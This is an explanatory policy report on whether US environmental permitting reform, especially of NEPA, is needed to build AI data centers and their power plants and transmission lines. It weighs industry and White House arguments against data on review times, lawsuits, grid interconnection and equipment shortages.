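# Permitting reform as a precondition for building AI data centers and their power supply in the United States

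## The argument and the rules it wants changed

Permitting means all the federal, state and local government approvals that a construction project needs. AI companies, think tanks and the federal government argue that the United States must speed up permitting before it can build the data centers that the most capable ("frontier") AI systems need, along with the power plants, pipelines and transmission lines that supply those centers. They warn that China will otherwise take the lead in AI. The Trump administration adopted this argument in its AI Action Plan of July 2025, and by the end of that year members of Congress had introduced several bills to change federal permitting.

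Much of the dispute concerns the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), a law in force since 1970 that requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of major actions before taking them.

### How a NEPA review works

NEPA binds federal agencies, so it affects a private developer only when the developer needs something from one, usually a permit, money or the use of federal land. The statute covers a "major federal action" with a "significant effect". Conversable Economist's *Re-Interpreting US Law for Environmental Permitting* (2025) recounts that in 1977 President Carter gave a White House office, the Council on Environmental Quality, authority to interpret those words, and that the council read them so broadly that almost any action with an arguable environmental effect came to need a review. President Trump revoked Carter's order in January 2025, but the statute still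 applies.

The agency first checks whether the action falls under a categorical exclusion, a class of actions it has already found normally harmless. The Interior Department, for example, has one for making arrests, according to the policy analyst Thomas Hochman, cited in Zvi Mowshowitz's *NEPA, Permitting and Energy Roundup #2*. If no exclusion fits, the agency usually writes an environmental assessment, a shorter study that decides whether the effects are likely to be significant. A finding of no significant impact ends the review, and the project can proceed. Otherwise the agency must prepare an environmental impact statement, which Gilliard and Jenkins (2025), writing for a legal group that opposes NEPA's present use, call the most extensive and costly form of review. The agency compares alternatives, publishes a draft statement, takes public comments and issues a final version before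 it records its decision.

Fervo Energy needed drilling sites on federal land for a geothermal plant in Utah that will supply Google, so the Bureau of Land Management wrote an environmental assessment, the middle level of review. In October 2024 the bureau found no significant impact.

NEPA does not require an agency to choose the least harmful option. CSIS's *Qualified Infrastructure Authorization* quotes Justice Kavanaugh, who called the law "a procedural cross-check, not a substantive roadblock" in the 2025 Supreme Court decision *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*. The Court also held that agencies need to study only the project in front of them, not upstream or downstream projects that are separate in time or place. Other statutes, such as the Endangered Species Act and the Clean Water Act, limit the harm a project can do. In the Center on Global Energy Policy's *How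 Texas plans to serve ‘infinite demand’*, Christy Goldfuss of the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, calls NEPA the "hanger" for the reviews under those statutes. Repealing NEPA would leave those statutes in force, but agencies would lose the procedure that brings the reviews' findings together.

Opponents of a project enforce NEPA by suing the agency in federal court. They typically argue that the review missed an effect or passed over a reasonable alternative. If the judge agrees, the two main remedies are vacatur, which cancels the approval, and remand, which sends the review back to the agency for correction and can leave the approval in place in the meantime.

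The sharpest disagreement about NEPA is over how much of this power courts should keep. Legal Planet's *A Stealth Repeal of NEPA* (2025) attacked a proposal in Congress to let project sponsors pay extra to escape judicial review, warning that without the threat of a suit, an agency could write a review of one or two sentences. Breakthrough Journal's *Beware Zombie NEPA* raised the same worry about the SPEED Act, a bill that would have limited courts to remanding an inadequate study to the agency, so the project could go ahead anyway. Critics of NEPA object to the lawsuits themselves. Mowshowitz (2023), in *Balsa Update and General Thank You*, complained that opponents can sue over the paperwork, and that once the paperwork is in order the project proceeds "whether or not the underlying project makes sense".

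### Which parts of a data center project meet federal law

Many data centers never undergo NEPA review. The Congressional Research Service's *Data Center Energy Infrastructure* (2025) covers the approvals these projects need and finds no federal requirement that applies to all of them. State and local authorities usually regulate the building itself, which occupies a compact site. The table below lists the main approvals the report describes. The last column shows whether each one triggers NEPA, which the report does not address.

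| Part of the project | Who approves it | Does it trigger NEPA? |
|---|---|---|
| Data center on private land | Local zoning and state siting bodies | No |
| Filling wetlands or streams | Army Corps of Engineers, under Section 404 of the Clean Water Act | Yes, though general permits cover many small fills |
| Gas-fired plant on private land | State siting body; state or local air agency | Usually not |
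| Interstate gas pipeline | Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) | Yes |
| Gas pipeline within one state | State | Only through a federal permit, such as one for a water crossing |
| Transmission line | State utility commissions | Only where it needs federal land or a federal permit |
| New or restarted nuclear plant | Nuclear Regulatory Commission | Yes |
| Anything on federal land | The agency that manages the land | Yes |

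Air permits are the easiest to misunderstand because the Clean Air Act is a federal law, but state and local agencies issue most of the permits under it. A state's decision is not a federal action, so a gas plant on private land can need a Clean Air Act permit without needing NEPA review. Data centers have had relatively few air permits so far. In November 2025, Virginia had more than 660 data centers and listed 184 air permits for them, the vast majority covering diesel backup engines. That will change as developers turn to on-site power, which is generation built at a data center for its own use and usually fueled by gas, because large turbines that run all year emit far more than engines that start only in a blackout.

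The approval a gas pipeline needs depends on where it runs. A 4.5-gigawatt gas plant planned for data centers at Homer City, Pennsylvania, needs a certificate from the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission for its pipeline connection. Amazon's planned fuel cells in Columbus, Ohio, would draw on a new pipeline that stays inside the state, so Ohio alone approves the route.

Permitting transmission lines is also mostly up to the states. FERC has a "backstop" power to approve some interstate lines when a state will not, but only inside areas that the Department of Energy has designated, and as of December 2025 the department had not completed any designations. Utilities and grid operators handle interconnection, the process of studying and approving a new power plant's or large customer's link to the grid. Interconnection is often slow, but it is not an environmental review, so amending NEPA would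 not shorten it.

### The argument in four premises

The case for reform depends on four premises: frontier AI will require a certain amount of power by a certain date; the United States must build that power at home; permitting is the step that determines when a project is finished; and a change in law or procedure can shorten the permitting process.

Anthropic, an AI developer, makes the fullest statement of the argument in *Build AI in America* (2025). It estimates that American AI will need at least 50 gigawatts by 2028. It expects a single training run, the computation that produces a new model, to use a 2-gigawatt data center in 2027 and a 5-gigawatt one in 2028. With a handful of companies competing, frontier training would need 20 to 25 gigawatts in total. The rest would serve inference, the everyday use of finished models. Anthropic bases the 5-gigawatt figure partly on an October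 2024 report by Tim Fist and Arnab Datta of the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, which it cites as expecting data centers of that size between 2028 and 2030.

Anthropic checked its total against outside forecasts, which measure different things. One put computing equipment for AI in the United States at 56 gigawatts in 2028, excluding cooling. Another gave 74 to 132 gigawatts for American data centers of every kind. A 2023 forecast put AI's worldwide need at only 14 to 19 gigawatts by 2028. The Electric Power Research Institute, whose estimate the Congressional Research Service quotes, expected data center demand to grow by perhaps 50 gigawatts by 2030. That is similar to Anthropic's total but two years later, a large difference for an argument about deadlines.

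Anthropic gives less argument for the second premise than for the others. Inference works better close to its users, which is a reason to keep much of it in the country, but training doesn't need to be near them. Anthropic argues for training in America on the grounds of national security and jobs, and because it fears that companies will otherwise build abroad.

On the third premise the advocates part ways. The White House takes the strong position. In AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), a database copy of the plan, the central sentence holds that the environmental permitting system and other regulations make it "almost impossible" to build the infrastructure at the required speed. Anthropic describes three regulatory barriers, of which federal environmental review is one part of one:

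- **Permits** for land use and environmental effects, at federal, state and local level. Anthropic finds multiyear state and local zoning "especially onerous".
- **Transmission approvals**, mainly from state commissions. New lines have taken more than ten years on average since 2005.
- **Interconnection**, typically four to six years for a power plant.

It also cites shortages of electricians and a wait of about three years for domestically made transformers and circuit breakers. Its evidence on zoning comes from a survey of wind and solar developers, whose projects cover far more land than a data center. Even so, the timetable is tight, because a gigawatt-scale data center takes up to two years to build and nearly every approval must come before construction starts. A site meant to run in 2028 therefore needed its approvals by 2026.

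Anthropic's fourth premise is that the executive branch could make most of the reforms without Congress. Its main proposal is for developers to build on federal land, which would free them from state and local zoning but subject them to NEPA. Anthropic calls this trade "highly advantageous" because the federal government can speed up its own reviews but has little power over county zoning boards. Agencies could also study the general effects of AI data centers before anyone picks a site, and reuse that study later.

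Some environmental law specialists doubt that cutting review saves time. In testimony to Congress, the law professor Jamie Pleune argued that projects exempted from NEPA may be no faster or cheaper, since a review can expose design errors before construction makes them expensive to fix. Adelman, Engels, Pleune and colleagues add that early public engagement prevents delay by addressing local concerns before they become entrenched. Both points favor better reviews over fewer, but they don't justify delays that occur because an agency is short of staff or afraid of being sued.

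### A case first made about building in general

The campaign against NEPA is older than the AI buildout. Noahpinion's *The big NEPA roundup* dates from the fight over Senator Joe Manchin's energy permitting bill, and a later Noahpinion essay argued that NEPA blocks clean energy. Ezra Klein and Derek Thompson's book *Abundance* brought a similar complaint to a wide audience, as the Environmental Law Institute's *An “Abundance” of Questions* (2026) describes. The economist Eli Dourado has called NEPA the most harmful law in the United States. In the statement that Mowshowitz quotes, Dourado gives forest fires, litigation over SpaceX's Starbase launch site, and delay to anything the federal government is involved in as examples, but not AI.

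Balsa Research, the small think tank that Mowshowitz founded, fits the same pattern. In December 2023 Mowshowitz listed NEPA and AI as separate causes and wrote that Balsa had not intended to work on AI when it was funded a year earlier. He proposed replacing NEPA outright. An independent firm would weigh a project's costs and benefits within a fixed time and budget, a panel of stakeholders would vote, and people who suffered damage could win compensation but could not stop the work. In the AI part of the same post, by contrast, he called for registering large data centers and for a power to restrict the training of dangerous models. Balsa Research's *Frequently Asked Questions*, last updated in April 2024, puts NEPA after repeal of the Jones Act, a shipping law, and leaves AI policy to other groups. Balsa Research now concentrates on maritime policy.

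By early 2025 Mowshowitz had moved from wanting to replace NEPA to wanting to repeal it, mainly because of climate change. The post calling for repeal treats data centers mainly as a ready market for nuclear power. The link to AI policy is clearer in Mowshowitz's *America's AI Action Plan Is Pretty Good*, which supports the plan's permitting measures but mocks its "Full Racing Mindset".

Much of the case for permitting reform was developed for other kinds of projects, often long transmission lines and large sites on public land. That doesn't count against the argument, since a law that delays wind farms may well delay data centers, but someone still has to show that the case applies to data centers.

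### China and the language of a race

AI made the argument for permitting reform more urgent. The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) opens by describing a "race to achieve global dominance" and quotes President Trump calling technological dominance a "national security imperative". The plan contrasts American energy capacity, which it says has "stagnated since the 1970s", with China's rapid construction. According to its summary page, reversing that trend "requires streamlining permitting", along with a stronger grid and a larger workforce.

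By Anthropic's figures, China added over 400 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2024, and the United States added roughly a tenth of that. The technology writer Azeem Azhar notes that China had built 34 ultra-high-voltage transmission lines by the end of 2023, while the United States had built none. American export controls still limit China's access to the best chips, but Azhar argues that abundant power could let Chinese companies catch up once they have competitive chips of their own. Anthropic says permits in China typically take three to six months, partly because Beijing caps the number of days a city may spend on them and partly because local officials skirt environmental reviews. It also says the United States should not copy this.

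It is unclear how much of the gap comes from permitting. American electricity demand grew by less than 1 percent a year for two decades, so utilities had little reason to build much, regardless of the rules. China's total is also mostly solar and wind, which produce less electricity per gigawatt of capacity over a year than gas or nuclear plants. The third part of the Action Plan describes America as "the global leader on data center construction", which is hard to reconcile with "almost impossible" unless the worry is only about the future. The Congressional Research Service found in December 2025 that the industry had so far obtained enough electricity, though it expected this to become harder.

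Critics saw the AI Action Plan as deregulation with a new justification. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *America's AI action plan aims to gut regulation and expand manufacturing* (2025) put the plan's talk of dominance next to its proposals for gutting regulations, and Latitude Media's *What Trump's AI Action Plan says about energy* called it "an ode to deregulation" that favors fossil fuels. A stronger form of this objection is that "race" language wins exemptions the projects could not get on their merits.

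That objection has some force, because the administration's choice of energy sources suggests that adding power quickly is not its only goal. The executive order on data center permitting that accompanied the plan names gas, coal, nuclear and geothermal equipment and other "dispatchable baseload" sources, but not solar or wind, which account for most of China's growth. Gerard (2026), in *The Two Speeds of NEPA Review at Burgum’s DOI*, found that the administration was speeding up environmental permitting except for wind and solar.

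That particular charge doesn't apply to Anthropic, because it wants developers to be free to use any energy source and thinks solar, batteries and geothermal may be the most economical in the near term. But it asks for national-security exemptions from ordinary NEPA procedure that are broader than the existing one for emergencies, and it would be a major user of whatever gets built, though that interest doesn't make its argument wrong. Whether such exemptions would save any time depends on where review falls in a project's schedule.

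### What "precondition" means

Strictly speaking, permitting reform is a precondition for a project only if the project cannot meet its target date without it. Showing this requires evidence that permits are the binding constraint, not just that they are slow.

Suppose a data center's building takes 24 months to construct, its gas turbines take 42 months to arrive, and the federal review of its pipeline takes 30 months, all in parallel. The site opens after 42 months. Cutting the review to 12 months would not open it any sooner, because the turbines would still take 42 months. Now suppose a transmission line needs 48 months of review before its 36 months of construction can begin. The project takes 84 months, and halving the review would reduce that to 60.

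The order of the steps matters as much as their length. If the data center in the first case stood on federal land, and its builders had to wait for the 30-month review to finish before starting construction, it would open after 54 months. Cutting the review by 18 months, to 12, would bring the opening forward by only 12 months, to month 42, because the turbines would not arrive until then.

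## What records of federal reviews and lawsuits show

Researchers have used federal records to measure how long NEPA reviews take and how often they are challenged in court. These measurements don't show whether a review is what holds up a particular project, because that depends on what else the project is waiting for. But a four-year review could plausibly delay a data center's power supply, while a two-week review almost certainly could not.

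### How long reviews take

Most federal energy reviews are short. In *NEPA by the Numbers*, Zapatka and Landau (2026) analyzed about 32,000 of them for the Clean Air Task Force, an environmental group. Agencies used a categorical exclusion, which takes days or weeks, for 91 percent of them. This figure makes building look easier than it is, because many of the exclusions cover research grants and administrative tasks.

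The Council on Environmental Quality's *Environmental Impact Statement Timelines (2010-2024)* (2025) measures the time from the notice that opens a review to the final statement for 1,903 environmental impact statements. The median fell from 3.6 years for statements finished in 2019 to 2.2 years for those finished in 2024, so times were falling well before the Trump administration changed NEPA procedures in 2025. Most of the drop came before June 2023, when Congress set a two-year deadline. Part of the drop reversed an earlier rise, since the 2024 median was only 20 percent below the 2010 median.

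Advocates of reform often quote 4.5 years instead. That figure, from an earlier report, Council on Environmental Quality (2020), is the mean time to the agency's final decision for 2010 to 2018. The corresponding median was 3.5 years. A few very slow reviews pull the mean up. In the later report, 15 of the 1,903 statements took between 13 and 14 years. The Institute for Progress' *Breaking the NEPA Litigation Doom Loop* (2026) wrongly gives the council's latest median as more than four years.

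The council did not subtract pauses, whether the agency, the developer or Congress caused them, so none of these figures measures working time. It also counted only finished statements, so a difficult review still under way at the end of 2024 does not appear.

Federal review times differ widely between agencies, which government-wide medians don't show. *Measuring the NEPA Litigation Burden* (Ruple and Race, 2020) lists median times to the final decision by agency for 2010 to 2017. The median was 2.3 years at the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, which approves interstate gas pipelines, and 5.2 years at the Army Corps of Engineers, which issues wetland permits.

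Zapatka and Landau's data also bear on Anthropic's idea of a reusable general study of AI data centers. Impact statements that built on an earlier general study took a median of 593 days, compared with 1,087 for ordinary ones. But the general studies took a median of 914 days. A developer who had to wait for both would wait longer than for an ordinary statement, so the method helps only if agencies finish the general study early or reuse it for several sites. The samples were small, and the data cover low-carbon energy projects, not data centers.

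### Why both sides can cite true figures

Defenders of NEPA cite a very low lawsuit rate. Ruple and Race counted 1,499 NEPA suits between 2001 and 2013, about 115 a year, and estimated that agencies made 51,000 NEPA decisions a year. By those figures, opponents challenged 0.22 percent of decisions, or one in 450. The estimate of total decisions is rough because no central count exists, so Ruple and Race extrapolated from the number of impact statements.

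Critics cite much higher rates for large projects. Bennon and Wilson (2023), in *NEPA Litigation Over Large Energy and Transport Infrastructure Projects*, took 355 projects that completed an impact statement between 2010 and 2018 and searched legal databases for suits against each one. They found suits against 100 projects, or 28 percent, and 89 of those projects faced a NEPA claim. The rates for energy projects varied widely:

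| Type of project | Number in sample | Share that faced a lawsuit | Average length of review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solar | 22 | 64% | 2.4 years |
| Pipeline | 18 | 56% (50% in the article's text) | 2.1 years |
| Wind | 13 | 38% | 3.6 years |
| Transmission line | 42 | 31% | 3.8 years |
| Gas plant | 2 | 0% | 1.7 years |
| Nuclear | 2 | 0% | 6.3 years |

The low and high lawsuit rates are compatible because they have different denominators. Suppose federal agencies take 50,000 actions a year, of which 100 are large energy projects, and opponents sue over 60 of those projects and 50 of the other 49,900 actions. The overall lawsuit rate is 110 out of 50,000, or 0.22 percent, but the rate for large energy projects is 60 percent. The overall rate is the right one for judging how heavily NEPA burdens the government as a whole, while the rate for pipelines is the relevant one for a company planning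 a pipeline.

Ruple and Race's own data show the same contrast. Opponents challenged only one decision in 450, but courts ruled on the adequacy of 16.1 percent of final impact statements.

Research on wind and solar power shows a similar gap. Adelman (2024), in *Permitting Reform's False Choice*, argues that existing procedures can handle the growth of renewable energy. In a summary for the trade publication Utility Dive, Adelman reported that less than 5 percent of the wind and solar projects built between 2010 and 2021 needed a comprehensive federal review or an individually written permit. Large projects are more likely to need a full review, but projects reviewed under NEPA still made up only a small fraction of the renewable capacity added from 2010 to 2023, according to Resources' *Delays to Wind and Solar Energy Projects*.

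Projects that do need an impact statement are sued much more often. Fraas, Joiner and colleagues (2025) found in *Taking Green Energy Projects to Court* that nearly a third of such solar projects and half of such wind projects ended up in court. By contrast, the Environmental Law Institute cites a lawsuit rate of 1.5 percent for renewable projects in general. The solar rate in Fraas and colleagues' study is about half of Bennon and Wilson's, which is a reason not to rely heavily on a percentage based on 22 projects.

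Adelman's finding weakens the claim that NEPA holds back most renewable energy, but it covers only completed projects. It leaves out those that developers abandoned, and it can't show how many projects they put on private land to avoid federal review.

### What a lawsuit does to a project

Federal agencies usually win appeals over their environmental reviews. *Understanding NEPA Litigation*, by the Breakthrough Institute, a think tank that favors permitting reform, covers 387 appeals from 2013 to 2022. Agencies won about 80 percent of them, and 71 percent of those over energy projects. On average, an appeal ended 4.2 years after the agency published its review.

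*The Procedural Hangover*, the Breakthrough Institute's 2025 update, added cases from district courts, where most suits begin, bringing the total to more than 1,400. The median time in court was one year and seven months. Only 26 percent of rulings found a legal flaw and ordered the agency to fix it. For energy projects, the median time from the agency's approval to the final ruling was three years.

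The institute concludes that NEPA suits mostly serve to delay projects. The law professor Eric Biber disputes this in *Another Attempt to Measure NEPA’s Impact* (Legal Planet, 2025). He notes that the update still misses suits that never produced a decision in the legal database Westlaw, so it overstates how long suits last if the missing ones ended sooner. More important, a low success rate does not show that suits were frivolous, and a study of lawsuits alone can't show how the threat of a suit changed projects that nobody challenged. Biber accepts that the data on timing are useful.

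A lawsuit can also last longer than the delay it causes, because a developer can often keep building while the case continues. The Institute for Progress describes a Virginia transmission line, Surry-Skiffes Creek, that took more than seven years to permit. It began carrying power in February 2019. Three days later, an appeals court ruled that the Army Corps of Engineers had violated NEPA, but a district judge let the line keep running while the Corps did more study. By building before the ruling, the developer had risked having to take down 17 towers. Courts did halt work on another line, Cardinal-Hickory Creek, twice in five years.

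Fraas and colleagues come closer to measuring the harm lawsuits do. In their sample of wind and solar projects, lawsuits caused or contributed to the end of three projects and significantly delayed six more. That harm is real, but much smaller than one would expect from the number of suits.

### Projects that nobody proposed

Records of federal reviews and lawsuits leave out projects whose developers never applied because of the risk of a lawsuit. The Institute for Progress argues that this happens often. Developers cannot predict whether opponents will sue, how long a case will last or whether a judge will stop the work. Investors charge more for taking that risk, so projects that were only just worth building never get proposed. The institute calls this an "uncertainty tax".

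Bennon and Wilson found a decline in impact statements that fits this account. Federal agencies completed 1,776 in 1976 but only 577 in 1984, and between 120 and 167 a year in their data for the 2010s. They infer that agencies and developers pursued fewer projects with significant effects, or designed them to stay below the threshold for a full review. Some of these changes are a loss, but others serve the law's purpose. A developer who reroutes a road around a wetland to avoid an impact statement also spares the wetland. Agencies may also have made more use of categorical exclusions. The totals don't show how much each cause contributed, so the uncertainty tax remains plausible but unmeasured.

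### Fear of lawsuits or shortage of staff

The Institute for Progress also describes a "litigation doom loop", in which an agency reviews a project, opponents sue, a judge cancels the approval, and the agency has to review the project again. An agency that expects this has a reason to make its first review as hard to challenge in court as possible.

Bennon and Wilson explain how the threat of a lawsuit adds time. After an agency publishes a draft review, opponents comment that it missed something. The agency and the developer can then do more study, or publish the final version and risk a judge agreeing with the opponents. Transport agencies, which spend public money, seem more inclined to keep revising. New highways averaged 9.6 years in review and had a lawsuit rate of 26 percent. Private energy developers lose money while they wait, so they have more reason to finish quickly and risk a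 lawsuit. That would explain why pipelines have short reviews and frequent lawsuits, although Bennon and Wilson did not test this directly.

Better evidence comes from the Forest Service, the agency that faces the most NEPA suits. In a 2010 survey that Bennon and Wilson cite, its officials often ranked the likelihood of litigation above the expected environmental effects when deciding whether a project needed an impact statement. The threat of litigation may influence these decisions less at agencies that face fewer suits.

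In *Dispelling the Myths of Permitting Reform and Identifying Effective Pathways Forward*, legal scholars Adelman, Engels and colleagues (2025) reject reformers' assumptions that federal reviews and permits cause most project delays and that opponents routinely use environmental law to obstruct infrastructure. They argue that more money, staff and training would improve permitting, and that better coordination between agencies would remove delays caused by redundant or inconsistent standards.

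The Institute for Progress concedes that agencies have too few resources, which causes delay before anyone sues, and that other statutes would still slow projects even if judges never canceled another approval over NEPA. It gives the example of repairing a small bridge over a coastal stream, which may require Army permits under two different laws, a Coast Guard permit, and a state agency's approval, while two federal wildlife agencies each study a different species of fish. If any of this work delays an impact statement, the delay counts as NEPA time.

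The fall in review times after 2019 offers a rough test of whether fear of lawsuits or a lack of staff explains slow reviews. The median time for an impact statement fell by more than a third between 2019 and 2024, although Congress and the Supreme Court did little to change judges' power to cancel approvals until 2025. Agencies can evidently work faster without new limits on lawsuits. This does not prove that staffing made the difference, because the mix of projects may have changed, and fear of lawsuits could still have kept reviews longer than necessary. The two causes can also compound each other, since an agency that writes longer reviews to protect itself needs more staff.

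Both camps see a danger in simply rushing reviews. Ruple and Race found that agencies with faster reviews tended to face more lawsuits, though the pattern was not statistically significant. The Institute for Progress warns that shorter deadlines could make reviews more vulnerable in court and so increase the total delay.

### From energy projects to data centers

Almost none of these records concern data centers. Bennon and Wilson had no category for them, and Zapatka and Landau studied only energy-related reviews. Any conclusion about AI therefore has to be based on records of the transmission lines, pipelines and power plants that supply data centers.

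The inference is strongest for long transmission lines that need federal land or a federal permit. They are the largest group of energy projects in Bennon and Wilson's sample. Their reviews averaged nearly four years, and almost a third of the projects faced lawsuits. *Permitting Comments for Senate Environment and Public Works Committee*, by the renewable energy trade group ACORE, reports a similar pattern in FAST-41, a federal program that coordinates permits for large projects and publishes their timetables. As of June 2024, transmission lines made up half of the FAST-41 projects whose impact statements had taken more than 4.5 years. These findings do not extend to lines that need only state approval.

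Interstate gas pipelines are the next best case. All of them need federal approval, and about half of those in Bennon and Wilson's sample faced a lawsuit. But their reviews were fairly short. The short connection that a single gas plant needs may require only an environmental assessment, so major pipelines are a poor guide to it. Zapatka and Landau's newer data can't resolve the question, because they contain few records from the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission.

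The records are much weaker evidence about power plants. They cover only two gas plants and two nuclear projects, too few to give a meaningful lawsuit rate, and a gas plant on private land usually needs no NEPA review. Solar farms that needed an impact statement had a high lawsuit rate, but about 95 percent of American solar capacity is on private land, where most projects avoid NEPA.

Anthropic's proposal to build data centers on federal land would bring them under NEPA. For any that required a full environmental impact statement, the 28 percent lawsuit rate for large projects would be a better guide than the 0.22 percent rate for federal decisions in general.

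## What has delayed real data centers and their power

The best-documented cause of delay at American data centers is the wait for grid connections, new power lines and electrical equipment. Local opposition comes second and grew quickly in 2026. Federal environmental permits for the data center itself come last, because most sites need few or none. This ranking is rough, since companies rarely explain publicly why a site opened late.

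### Federal permits for the site

Builders used to consider the Army Corps of Engineers' permit for filling wetlands and streams their most burdensome approval. The Biden White House said in *AI Assessment* (2025) that the usual wait for one was 18 months to two years.

Many data centers now avoid that wait. In 2023 the Supreme Court sharply reduced the number of streams and wetlands that the Clean Water Act protects. *The 'time-consuming' permits dozens of data centers are skipping* (Willson, 2026), an E&E News investigation, drew on 95 Army Corps documents and permit records from January 2024 to June 2026. It found at least 26 data centers being built in streams or wetlands under streamlined permits, and dozens more, in states such as Texas, Utah and West Virginia, with no wetland permit. One of the sites without a permit covers more than 600 acres in Milam County, Texas, and is linked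 to Stargate, the data center venture of OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank. Its developers withdrew their application after the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) told regulators to take an even narrower view of which waters the law covers.

These counts are minimums. Industry experts told Willson that some developers in dry states may never contact the regulators, so Corps records can't show what share of all data centers skip the permit.

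Faster permitting can leave neighbors uninformed about a project. An Amazon-backed data center near Canton, Ohio, received the only federal permit it needed in August 2025, and the public had no chance to comment. One resident learned of the project the following winter, when construction equipment was already on the site. Sara Gonzalez-Rothi, a law professor and former Biden administration water official, argues that permits exist partly to tell the public what is planned. The federal government also can't pursue companies for damage to waters that the act no longer covers, which leaves enforcement to the states.

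The Bloomberg article *Data Center Opponents Won’t Be Thwarted by New US Permitting Law* (Liu, Thornton and Stock, 2026) reports that the vast majority of data centers stand on private land. Their developers therefore mainly need state and local approval.

### How many projects run late

Sightline Climate, an energy research firm, found that more than a quarter of the 110 data center projects due in 2025 ran late, according to Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026). For 2026, the firm expected trouble at 30 to 50 percent of 140 projects, which together would need 16 gigawatts. Hiar (2026), in *Data center construction delays grow*, reports that Sightline blamed power constraints, community opposition and shortages of grid equipment. TechSpot (2026) names equipment and power as the main causes, and adds that only about 5 of the 16 gigawatts were under construction. Axios and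 TechSpot differ on which projects Sightline counted, as Axios describes a global boom while TechSpot treats all 140 projects as American.

Other researchers reached similar numbers by different methods. The analytics company SynMax estimated from satellite images that about 40 percent of sites were at risk of delay, though the companies building them denied it, according to Tom's Hardware's *Analytics group signals possible delays at 40% of AI data center construction*. A white paper described in Oxford Smith School's *35-50% of planned AI data centres are behind schedule* (2026) put the share at up to half.

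SemiAnalysis, a research firm that sells its own data center forecasts, rejects the claim that half of the capacity due in 2026 is late. It argues that such estimates take company announcements at face value. This is a serious problem for any count of delays, because a project announced for 2026 without land, power or customers will miss its date even though nothing in particular held it up.

Poor disclosure makes the problem worse. The developer QTS publishes the status of its projects. Sightline could therefore see that about a quarter of QTS's pipeline of nearly 5 gigawatts was still under construction after the promised date, the end of 2025. Latitude Media reported that Amazon, Meta and Stargate don't share their timelines.

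Figures for completed capacity involve less of this guesswork. The real estate firm CBRE found that supply in North America's primary data center markets grew by 33.7 percent, or roughly 2,700 megawatts, in the year to mid-2026, reaching a record 10,903 megawatts, according to Data Center Frontier's *CBRE* (2026). Another 7,481 megawatts were under construction, also a record, and customers had already leased 80 percent of that. Only 1.4 percent of finished capacity was vacant. Demand is clearly outpacing construction, but builders are still adding capacity.

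CBRE's total excludes sites outside the primary markets. The research group Epoch AI uses satellite images and permit records to track the largest AI sites wherever they are. Its *AI data centers* reports that the largest go from empty land to operation in under two years, and its *AI energy use* reports that the record for power capacity at a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. Neither finding fits the AI Action Plan's phrase "almost impossible", at least for the companies with the most money.

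### Waiting for the grid

The best national figures on interconnection cover only new power plants, which matter to a data center when existing plants can't meet its demand.

New power plants take about five years to go from requesting a grid connection to operating. The Biden White House gave a median of five years for projects built in 2023, compared with a typical wait of less than two years for those built between 2000 and 2007. *Queues Are Healing* (2026), by Interconnection.fyi, a company that tracks connection requests, gives a median of 4.8 years for plants that began operating in the first half of 2026, down from 5.5 years for those completed in 2025. The trade group Advanced Energy United (2026) gives five years for 2025.

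Grid studies take up only part of that time. In 2025 the median project took well over three years to get from its request to a signed connection agreement, according to the American Public Power Association's summary of research by Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory. The remaining time includes construction, and developers must also arrange land-use permits, equipment, finance and a buyer for the power. Delays in any of these steps lengthen the median.

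The median also covers only the minority of projects that began operating. Of the capacity in applications filed between 2000 and 2020, only 13 percent was operating by the end of 2025, and developers had withdrawn 75 percent. Many withdrawn projects were probably speculative, so the country probably lost less usable power than the withdrawals suggest.

The medians for completed plants are also slow to reflect reform. A plant that opened in early 2026 typically applied in 2021, two years before the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission overhauled the interconnection process. Withdrawals reflect changes sooner. Projects that dropped out in the first half of 2026 had waited a median of 21 months, compared with 35 months for those that dropped out in 2025. Interconnection.fyi interprets this as a sign that the overhaul is working, because weak projects now leave earlier. Berkeley Lab considers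 it too early to understand the full effect.

There is less evidence on the data centers' own grid connections. The White House assessment cited an Energy Department finding that large technology companies were requesting connections of 300 to 1,000 megawatts or more with one to three years' notice, which strained local grids. In Virginia, a lack of transmission capacity had begun to slow utilities' handling of new data centers. The White House estimated that where existing lines are inadequate, building new ones takes four years on average. A line that crosses federal land may also need a long NEPA review.

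Power often determines when a data center can open because power plants take longer to build than data centers. The consultancy Deloitte estimates that building a data center takes a year or two. If the local grid has no spare capacity and the developer needs a new power plant, the plant would be ready about three years after the data center, even if work on both started on the same day.

### Turbines and transformers

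Getting equipment can take even longer than getting a grid connection. According to Deloitte, gas plant developers who have not yet contracted for equipment should not expect power until the 2030s. More buyers are also competing for it. Interconnection.fyi counted 305 gigawatts of gas plants seeking a grid connection in June 2026, up 66 percent since the end of 2024. That count excludes off-grid plants built to serve a single data center.

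Introl's *US Data Center Construction Drops for First Time Since 2020* gives a delivery time of 128 to 144 weeks for transformers, or about two and a half years. Introl is a vendor and does not measure the market itself, but its figure is close to the three years that Anthropic reported for domestic transformers and circuit breakers. Switchgear, the equipment that controls and protects electrical circuits, takes 45 to 80 weeks. The fall in construction described in the article's title has since reversed, as CBRE's record for the first half of 2026 shows.

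Changing environmental law won't make factories produce turbines faster. It could still help a developer who won't pay for a turbine until the plant has its permits, because that developer waits first for the permits and then for the turbine.

Renewable power and batteries can avoid some of these delays. Deloitte notes that they can be ready as quickly as a data center, and that they made up 92 percent of the generating capacity planned for the grid in 2025. But there may be too little land beside the data center to generate enough power, and a transmission line from a distant wind or solar farm can take more than a decade to complete.

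### On-site gas and its pollution

Developers who can get turbines often build their own gas plants to avoid waiting for the grid. The environmental law group Earthjustice claims that 80 percent of the data centers under development that bring their own power will rely on gas, according to Heatmap's *The Data Center Backlash Is Coming for Permitting Reform* (2026).

The research firm BloombergNEF estimated in November 2026 that the gas plants planned for data center sites would raise greenhouse gas emissions from the US power sector by about 10 percent over their 2025 level, as Liu and colleagues report. The estimate assumes that developers complete every planned plant, which the turbine shortage makes unlikely, so 10 percent is better read as an upper limit on current plans than as a forecast. It also excludes the smog and soot that reach people living nearby. In the summer of 2026, the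 EPA exempted "islanded" power sources, which serve a data center without connecting to the grid, from rules on some pollutants that cause acid rain.

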